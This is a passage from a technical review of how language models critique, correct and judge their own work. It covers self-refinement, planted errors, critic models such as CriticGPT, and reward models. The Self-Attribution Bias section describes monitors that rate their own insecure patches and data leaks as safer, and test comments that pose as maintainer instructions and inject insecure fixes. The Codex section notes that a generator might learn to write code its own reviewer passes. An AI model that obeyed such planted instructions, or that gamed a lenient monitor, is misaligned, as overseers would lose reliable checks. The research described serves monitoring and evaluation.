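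Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, followed such changes over several rounds and combined revision with voting. They tested four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on five sets of mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight separate solutions to a problem, then revised each solution over four rounds. In each round, the model continued or rewrote the solution, criticised it and corrected it. The scaffold then took a vote on the final answers.

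In some models and rounds, the corrections made more individual solutions wrong than right. The vote hid much of this damage, because a mistake in one solution out of eight rarely changes the majority. The method still beat a plain vote among eight answers by 4.5 to 12.5 points on average, depending on the model.

The comparison favors refinement, which as described takes 104 calls per problem, while the plain vote takes 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the two with equal compute. They argue that extra samples mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning, which would limit how much a larger vote could help, but they didn't run one.

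The criticism step also contributed little of the gain. On the MATH500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a plain vote, 58.0% with the full method, and 55.6% with the full method minus criticism. Most of the improvement therefore came from continuing and rewriting the solutions.

Counting correct answers can also miss errors introduced into the reasoning. Bilal and colleagues present a geometry problem as a success in which the critic detects a flaw and the model rebuilds its solution. The triangle has $AB = BC$, so the angles at $A$ and $C$ are equal. The first solution used this and got the right answer, 28°. The critic later proposed an equation that would make the angle negative, and the rebuilt solution wrongly made the angles at $B$ and $C$ equal. It still arrived at 28°, so it would be counted as correct.

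### Which role needs the larger model

Self-Refine gave all three roles to one model. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) varied the model in each role separately, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion. The tasks were planning meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles, speeding up code and filling in a missing sentence of a story. Each run had one round of criticism and revision.

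The table shows how much the final score varied when one role used each Qwen3 size in turn and the other two stayed at 32B. The story task has its own scale, and the other figures are percentage points.

| Task | Generator | Critic | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Faster code | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
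| Story sentence | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task, and the same was true for Gemma. But even the 0.6B critic added between 4.6 and 11.1 points on the first four tasks, compared with asking the reviser to improve the draft without criticism.

One explanation is that the larger critic wasn't much more trustworthy. When Yang and colleagues rated samples of criticism by hand, 70% of the 32B critic's comments on the logic puzzles contained no misleading advice, compared with 64% of the 0.6B critic's. The larger critic's main advantage was that it found more errors, but the reviser didn't always act on them. A large reviser can also solve much of the task again by itself, so some of its advantage may have little to do with following criticism.

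A small reviser could do harm. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the final output was worse than the first draft. Yang and colleagues examined 50 failures of the 0.6B reviser and found that in 41 of them, the reviser had changed parts of the draft that were already correct, even though the criticism wasn't misleading.

This seems to contradict Madaan and colleagues, who blamed the criticism for nearly all of their failures. But Madaan and colleagues used the same strong model in every role, whereas Yang and colleagues took their 50 cases from the most lopsided arrangement, with a 32B generator and critic and a 0.6B reviser. A designer can't assume either stage is always the weak one. Yang and colleagues also limited each output to 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room for the long reasoning that newer models do before they answer.

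### Frontier models reconsidering a decision

There is less evidence on the strongest current models. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, tested five frontier models on 248 decisions from research projects that AI agents had carried out under human supervision. Each model chose between the agent's original plan and the plan a senior researcher had substituted, which counted as the correct answer. In one case, a small language model had scored zero on some coding tasks. The agent planned to try a larger model, while the researcher planned to check the scoring program, which turned out to be faulty.

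The models then reconsidered their choices twice without feedback. In the first review, they corrected 422 wrong choices and changed 302 right ones to wrong, which raised accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. In the second, they corrected 264 and changed 305 to wrong, and accuracy fell to 42.3%.

The rise in accuracy in the first result does not seem to come from successful self-correction. The figures fit a total of 2,480 choices, with every model shown each pair of plans in both orders. On that basis, the first review changed about 28% of the wrong choices and 31% of the right ones, so the models were no more likely to change a wrong choice than a right one. Accuracy rose only because most of the choices were wrong to begin with, and choosing at random would have raised it to about 50%.

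Sun and colleagues selected cases on which models' answers varied, so accuracy on ordinary research decisions may be quite different. Repeating the process can also backfire. The second review still changed 28% of the right choices to wrong ones, but corrected only 19% of the wrong ones.

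## The same model judging its own work and a stranger's

In the self-correction experiments by Huang and colleagues, the model reviewed an answer that appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation. A scaffold could instead paste the same text into a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether doing so changes the model's verdict.

### One patch in three places

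A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate a piece of work, such as a code change or *patch*, in three placements:

- **Same turn.** The model writes the patch and rates it within a single response.
- **Earlier turn.** The patch stands in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
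- **Fresh context.** The patch appears in the user's message at the start of a new conversation, as a proposal with no named author.

A model shows *self-attribution bias* when it rates work as more correct or less risky because the work appears in an assistant turn rather than in a fresh context.

They also varied who had produced the work. A monitor is *on-policy* when it rates its own model's output and *off-policy* when it rates work from another source. The scaffold controls how the work is attributed, so it can present a patch from another source as the model's earlier turn, or the model's own patch as someone else's.

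The study reports ten models but names eleven, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test code correctness, the researchers had the models fix real software bugs and used the projects' own tests to determine which patches worked. To test code risk, they hid comments in the code that posed as maintainers' instructions and steered the model toward insecure patches. They kept only the cases where the model had complied, then asked it to rate the risk or recommend whether to approve the patch. The computer-use tasks included 200 prepared scenarios, many with phishing emails, and a simulated office where an agent could leak confidential documents.

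On code correctness, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 for an earlier turn and 0.89 in the same turn. These figures appear to be for GPT-5 rating its own patches, not an average over all the models. The ratings put a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs in a fresh context and about 11 of 100 in the same turn, mainly because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

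In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. Some ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. When the patch stayed in the user's message, the patch's average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, at least when Claude Sonnet 4 rated code risk.

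GPT-5 could therefore judge its own code well, as long as the code didn't appear in its own turn. The weights were the same wherever the code was placed, so a figure for how well a model detects bad code means little unless we know the context in which the model judged the code.

### Why stored examples flatter a monitor

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of labelled examples, often written by people or other models. Such tests can hide the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even with the patches in an assistant turn. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that putting them there was harmless.

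That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but the ratings across all pairs of models support the same conclusion. On code, ratings were inflated mostly when a model judged its own work. If an assistant turn simply made every judge more lenient, ratings of other models' patches should have risen just as much.

The bias can also make a threshold too lenient. Suppose faulty patches in the stored examples mostly score below 4, so the developer blocks anything under 4. Once deployed, the monitor rates its own model's patches and gives the faulty ones two extra points. A faulty patch that would have scored 3 now scores 5 and goes through.

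A model's recognition of its own work can't be the whole explanation, however. In the 200 prepared scenarios, models gave supplied actions lower risk ratings when the actions appeared as their own. The results on supplied essays are harder to interpret, because the text of *Self-Attribution Bias* reports leniency but its ranking of models labels seven out of ten as stricter towards essays placed in their own turn. Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

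Keeping the review in the same conversation is practical because a follow-up question can reuse computation from earlier turns. Khullar and colleagues instead recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context. They studied only short interactions, so the size of the bias in long agent runs is unknown.

### An error planted on either side of the conversation

Khullar and colleagues asked the model to rate a patch. *Self-Correction Bench*, by Ken Tsui, tests whether a model corrects an error without being asked. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted text is "The answer is 3." The model replies that the answer is 2 when this text is in the user's message, but ends its turn without a correction when the text is at the start of its own turn.

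The *self-correction blind spot* is the relative loss from moving the error into the model's turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}.$$

On very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the correct answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was $1 - 0.427/0.997$, or about 57%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

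Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers on the three sets of questions.

| Placement of the error | Simple questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| User's turn | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

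Every item contains an error, so "Wait" could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The figures therefore count corrected errors but leave out newly introduced ones, which made many of the self-correction loops fail.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones. A model can usually see that 1 + 1 isn't 3, and it probably wouldn't have written that itself. A natural error may come from a misunderstanding that the model still has when it rereads the text. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and missed, and showed them to the same models as user text. They reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The models had the knowledge to fix at least that share of the errors, but the result suggests that a new context alone would fix few of them. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models overlook fixable mistakes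 in ordinary use.

The large effect of planted errors seems to conflict with the fair ratings that strangers' code received in an assistant turn. One likely reason is that Tsui's main test doesn't prompt the model to check its work. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and told the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory block.

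The outside copy raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points for the one model tested, so repetition doesn't explain the gain. But final-answer accuracy hardly changed, because the models often recomputed the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. An outside label may therefore help a scaffold that needs a list of faults more than one that needs a correct answer. Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had failed to flag the error without the audit request, so the gains aren't representative of ordinary use.

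An outside label is also easy to undermine. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a planted claim from the memory block in 3.3% of cases, but adding a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true raised this to 70%.

Chen and colleagues argue that "Wait" is incidental, because starting a user's message with the word didn't improve results in most cases. Their test doesn't settle the matter, since Tsui put "Wait" at the end of the model's own turn. Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in the user's turn with their activity when it was in the model's own turn. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the pattern for user errors raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error was actually in the user's turn. "Wait" produced almost no shift in that direction, so it probably works in a different way.

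### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal theory. They represent the model's internal state at step $t$ as a vector $h_t$ and follow a small disturbance from one step to the next:

$$J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}, \qquad F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t.$$

The matrix $J_t$ describes how one step stretches or shrinks the disturbance, and $F_T$ combines all $T$ steps. The *spectral radius* $\rho(F_T)$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of $F_T$, which gives the long-run growth factor if the same operation repeats. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho(F_T) \geq 1$. The model's own errors would then persist or grow until they distort the state it needs to detect them.

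The result rests on three assumptions. Each step can stretch a disturbance only by a limited factor. Each state equals the previous one plus a smooth change, $h_t = h_{t-1} + f(h_{t-1}, x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is the earlier text. And the largest eigenvalue is simple, meaning that it occurs only once. (A fourth assumption concerns a separate result about training.)

The second assumption doesn't fit the transformer, the usual architecture of language models. A transformer adds changes to a running state from layer to layer within each position in the text, but information passes between positions through a different mechanism, called attention.

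The proof also treats a model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state and an outside error as text in the prompt. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are planted text, so the theory does not account for the difference it is supposed to explain.

Its account of "Wait" has a further problem. It predicts that a word triggers correction if the relative size of the disturbance it causes, $\kappa$, satisfies

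$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

When $\rho \geq 1$, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word that causes a disturbance would work. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in that range, which is where the blind spot occurs in their theory. To match the observed effect of "Wait", they use $\rho = 0.95$, where the theory predicts no blind spot. They also derive an upper limit on $\kappa$, then turn it into a lower limit without a convincing reason.

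They do report that conventionally fine-tuned models had $\rho$ above 1 and large blind spots, while models trained by reinforcement learning had $\rho$ below 1 and small blind spots. But the two groups could differ in many other ways. Tsui's explanation is simpler and has better support. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct an error, and training one model on 5,306 texts with many such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

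### Favouring one's own text

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own text over alternatives. It differs from self-attribution bias, where the text stays the same and only its placement changes. Self-preference could persist in a fresh context, because a judge may favour its own style or reasoning even when the text isn't labelled as its own.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to self-preference. But a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing on a hard question.

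In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated guessing from favouritism. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how strongly the judge still favoured its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

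On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 35.3%, but only 6.5 points remained after the correction. For Qwen2.5-7B the difference was −6.5 points, so it favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. For Gemma 2 9B, on a different test, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this correction, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. Their introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but the abstract uses the same number for a different quantity, so it is safer to rely on the individual results.

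Some self-preference seems to be real. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had judges mark outputs against lists of criteria and measured self-preference as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that a judge favoured its own outputs. Among the outputs that judges found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions. The preference was stronger when a judge recognised an output as its own.

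Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then rated one another's selections. Self-preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two adjacent scores.

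Labels still had an effect. Selections marked "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and those marked as another language model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship hardly mattered, but the two studies may have found effects of similar size and compared them with different things. The shift of 0.4 is about 7% of a scale from 1 to 7, and the half-point variation that Khullar and colleagues treated as small is 5% of theirs. Story ideas also leave more room for a label to influence the score than code that either works or fails.

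### What a fresh context is worth

A common complaint is that a model tends to approve work from the same session. If so, a review in a new conversation should find more faults. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The table gives the F1 score for four ways to review them. F1 combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of planted errors found, and 100% is perfect.

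| Review | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, with the original request added | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review after the first | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of *Cross-Context Review* claimed a significant advantage over both. Song withdrew the broader claim after excluding a run whose records he couldn't verify and averaging over the remaining runs.

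The experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of context. The fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the old ones in Korean, and a program compared both with a Korean list of errors. The errors were also planted, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that bias on code was strongest when a model rated its own work. A fresh context might therefore help more with natural errors, if the model can recognise them at all.

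The model found less than 30% of the planted errors in each of the four arrangements, so the choice of session mattered less than its weakness as a reviewer. A different model might catch some of what this one missed, although different models also make some of the same errors.

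## Critics trained to find faults in code

The reviewer in Song's experiment had only a prompt to guide it. A model trained specifically to criticise might do better. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained such models at OpenAI. They also asked whether a model that can detect a faulty answer can identify the fault, a question that applies to any critic.

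### Telling that an answer is wrong and saying why

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write answers, judge whether an answer had any flaw, and describe a flaw. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the setting was a video game.

To compare these three abilities on one scale, they measured how well each would do at supplying a good answer. The model writes $N$ answers to the same question, and then:

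- $G$ (generation) is the average quality of a single answer.
- $D$ (discrimination) is the average quality of the answer that the model rates least likely to be flawed.
- $C$ (critique) is the average quality of the answer that draws the least severe criticism, after a person has thrown out invalid criticisms.

The gaps are the differences between them:

$$GD = D - G, \qquad GC = C - G, \qquad CD = D - C.$$

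Suppose a model's single answers are right 60% of the time. If it writes two answers, the one chosen using its ratings is right 72% of the time, and the one chosen using its criticisms is right 68% of the time. Then $GD$ is 12 points, $GC$ is 8 and $CD$ is 4. A positive $CD$ gap suggests that the model detects some faults that it doesn't put into words.

With $N = 2$, Saunders and colleagues found positive $GD$ and $GC$ gaps wherever the model could do the task at all. The $CD$ gap was positive for summaries and logic puzzles, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, its size changed little as the models improved. The $CD$ gap reflects more than unspoken knowledge, because a model may rate a summary poorly for its writing style without having found any particular flaw. Critiques also have an advantage in this test, because a person checks them but nobody checks the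 ratings.

Model-written criticisms helped people find flaws that the writers of some summaries had deliberately made hard to spot. Labellers who saw eight criticisms found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers who worked alone.

### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied critic models to code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that read a request and a piece of code, then quoted parts of the code and commented on them.

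For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

When code contains a planted bug, the people rating critiques can check whether each critique catches it. On ordinary code, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and they could miss the most important bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations.

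After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. The form used scales from 1 to 7 and asked whether the critique:

- identified the planted bug
- missed any clear and severe problem
- contained a nitpick
- contained a fake problem
- was concise
- was good overall, relative to the others.

A reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, so in the final evaluation nobody rated their own.

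### More real bugs, more invented ones

One request was for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT found a real security hole in this check, which would also accept files in a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir-old`. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the request hadn't mentioned writing to them.

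This combination was typical. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also to include a nitpick or an invented fault. Longer critiques therefore had higher *recall* (the share of real faults found) and lower *precision* (the share of reported faults that are real).

McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search. The scaffold inserted the symbol that opens a quotation from the code, which forced the critic to comment on something. It sampled four continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and extended those in the same way. After four rounds it had 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

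$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

A critique's total score is its reward-model score plus $\lambda$ for each passage it quotes. If a critique with two quoted passages has a reward-model score of 1.0 and one with five has a score of 0.4, the first has the higher total at $\lambda = 0.1$ (1.2 to 0.9), but the second does at $\lambda = 0.3$ (1.9 to 1.6). An operator can therefore make the critic more thorough or more cautious by changing $\lambda$, without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for producing training data, because testing each one would mean training a separate model on the results.

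### The critic, the contractor and the two together

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code and look things up. Raters still preferred the model-written critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs.

The table shows preferences on naturally occurring bugs, with ties counted as half a win. Contractors had already caught each of these bugs, so the set leaves out bugs that people overlook.

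| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT with a prompt | 62.7% |

Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented faults and nitpicks, but more than critiques by people working alone.

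Training also gave CriticGPT an advantage over a prompted model. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match it on planted bugs. This is a rough extrapolation, and CriticGPT had trained on planted bugs. On natural bugs, without the search, CriticGPT was less comprehensive than ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to omit kinds of error that were rare among the planted ones. ChatGPT had also received more training overall. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale.

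The critic could also find problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, and asked people to review those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only cases the critic had flagged, and its criticism may have swayed the reviewers.

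Critiques from an early version of the critic, which lacked the search, did not significantly help contractors on a harder test. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running either one.

To study the gap between discrimination and critique, McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, the critic still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no verdicts therefore don't reflect every fault it can find, so a $CD$ gap near zero wouldn't show that its critiques included them all.

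### Rewarding a critic for the revision

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded a critic based on the answer that followed its critique. An actor model solved a mathematics problem, the critic commented, and the actor revised its solution. Both models started from the same base model, but only the critic's weights changed during this training.

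The simplest reward, 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 otherwise, made the critic too conservative. The critic got better at preserving right answers but not much better at getting wrong ones fixed.

Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a repaired answer and 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. That made the critic too aggressive, and a short calculation shows why. Let $q$ be the probability that the first answer is right. Suppose an objection breaks a right answer as often as it repairs a wrong one, with probability $r$. Objecting then changes the expected reward by

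$$(1-q)\,r - 0.2\,q\,r,$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is below about 0.83. The critic would gain by objecting to an answer that was 80% likely to be right.

Their solution was to reward verdicts as well as repairs. In the first stage, the critic earned a reward only for judging correctly whether the original answer was right. In the second, it earned

$$r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dis}},$$

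where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is right and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 if the verdict on the original was right. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the critic raised accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4% and judged 85.2% of the original answers correctly. An earlier method that rewarded only the revision reached 53.9%, with 71.4% of verdicts correct. On a set of algebra questions, the critic raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. Removing parts of the method lowered accuracy modestly. For the 3B model on MATH, it fell from 48.6% to 47.6% without the first stage, and to 47.3% when the second stage no longer protected the quality of verdicts.

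### A better coder that couldn't grade its own programs

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used critique to train the generator itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning for code, a model writes a program and receives a reward equal to the share of tests it passes. Ruan and colleagues replaced 20% of these exercises with ones in which the model judged whether a finished program was correct. It received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if not. A program was labelled correct if it passed more than 80% of the tests, so some programs with that label may have contained bugs.

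For Qwen3-4B, the average score on a group of coding benchmarks was 44.8 before training, 45.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 47.2 after training on a mixture of writing and judging code. Training only on judging code lowered the score to 44.5. Learning to judge code apparently helped the model write code only when it was also trained on writing it.

Ruan and colleagues had the trained model write 10 programs for each problem and judge each one 64 times. Choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts brought no improvement. The $GD$ gap, a measure that Saunders and colleagues introduced, was about zero for $N = 10$, even though training in discrimination had improved generation.

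Ruan and colleagues argue that the model had learned to check its reasoning while it worked, and can't do so when it sees only the finished program. The Critique-RL results fit this explanation, since that critic saw the actor's whole worked solution, but the tasks and training also differed. Another possible explanation is that Critique-Coder practised on programs from another model, so it may have learned to recognise mistakes that it seldom made itself. Also, if the 10 programs for a problem were usually all correct or all incorrect, even a good judge could seldom have picked a better one.

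### Reviewers in daily use

CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code and couldn't run it or look at the rest of a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can do both. This reviewer is part of the company's Codex coding models and examines *pull requests*, which are changes that developers submit for review before adding them to a project.

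The reviewer favours precision over recall, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. In principle, a comment is worth making if

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0,$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose fixing a bug now saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. If the fault is a spelling mistake that would cost only 5 minutes later, the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly right. Checks used during training have different priorities, and there Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms in order to catch more errors.

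GPT-5 found many important bugs but raised many false alarms when given a standard prompt and only the changed lines of code. When it could also see the whole project and run code, it found more of the bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Training for code review improved the results further, so better access can close part of the gap between a prompted model and a trained critic.

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures don't measure precision directly, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes spending an hour on a comment that seemed wrong before realising it was right.

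Anthropic's code review tool uses several agents to look for bugs and then verify them to filter out false positives. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate may be higher, since engineers might ignore a bad comment without marking it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool, which doesn't approve changes itself.

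Trębacz notes that even with the whole project available, a reviewer has no information about what the developer intended and often can't access the full environment in which the code will run. A critic that uses the finished program may reveal faults that are hard to see in the code, but it would still have to guess what the developer intended.

The Codex reviewer also shares its weights with the generator, which raises the risk that the generator learns to write code that the reviewer passes. Trębacz and colleagues look for signs of this by comparing reviews of Codex's code with reviews of people's code. Pull request authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments when Codex had written all the code, and 53% when people had written it. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But in a test on known bugs, it consistently found a smaller share of those in Codex's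 code, and its performance on that code fell faster when it had less compute for reasoning. The bugs in Codex's code may have been harder to find. The test also includes only bugs that people had already identified, so it leaves out any that both the reviewer and the developers missed.

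## Reward models that choose among answers

A reward model's score does little to help the generator repair an answer, but the scaffold can use it to choose between finished ones. In *best-of-n* sampling, the generator writes $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to the same request $x$, the reward model $\hat r$ scores each one, and the scaffold keeps the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{i \le n} \hat r(x, y_i).$$

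CriticGPT's search similarly used a reward model to choose one critique out of 28. Unlike a vote, best-of-n also works for essays or dialogue, but it can only be as good as the scorer. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), using a verifier to pick among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy from 48.3% to 49.8%. Always picking a correct attempt when there was one would have given 60.5%.

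### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a finished answer, while a *process reward model* scores every step of the reasoning. In the earlier problem about Terry's yogurts, a solution might have three steps: he eats 60 yogurts in 30 days, 60 yogurts are 15 packs of four, and 15 packs cost \$75. An outcome model would return one score for this solution, and a process model would return three. If the second step were wrong, giving 20 packs instead of 15, a good process model would give it a low score, and the scaffold could abandon the attempt before the third step.

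Process scores can also catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, as in the earlier geometry problem. Training an outcome model only on whether final answers are right does little to make it score such solutions lower. However, training a process model requires a person or program to label individual steps.

The scaffold also needs a rule for combining the step scores, and the choice of rule can change which solution wins. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.9, and another has three steps that each score 0.8. If the scaffold multiplies the scores, the short solution wins by 0.51 to 0.35. If it uses each solution's lowest step score, the long one wins by 0.9 to 0.8.

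### A ceiling that more attempts don't raise

Instead of ranking a batch of answers, a scaffold can use a checker that accepts or rejects each one, and retry until the checker accepts. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$. The checker accepts a right answer with probability $c$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

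Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time, the checker accepts 18 right answers and 4 wrong ones per 100 attempts, so 82% of accepted answers are right. If the generator is right only 1% of the time, the checker accepts 0.9 right answers and about 5 wrong ones per 100 attempts, so 15% of accepted answers are right.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If the attempts are independent, a rejection doesn't change the next attempt's chances. The weaker generator needs about 17 attempts on average before the checker accepts an answer, compared with 4.5 for the stronger one, but allowing it a thousand attempts wouldn't change the 15%.

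A better checker would make accepted answers more likely to be right. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $c/f$, where $c$ is the share of right answers the checker accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. This ratio is 18 here. For the weaker generator's accepted answers to be right 90% of the time, it would have to be 891, so a checker that still accepts 90% of right answers could accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand. False rejections also make accepted answers less reliable, unless $f = 0$, when they only increase the number of attempts needed. If the checker accepted only 45% of right answers, the stronger generator's accepted answers would be right 69% of the time. A formal proof checker comes close to $f = 0$, but a test suite usually doesn't.

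### Weak programmers with unlimited attempts

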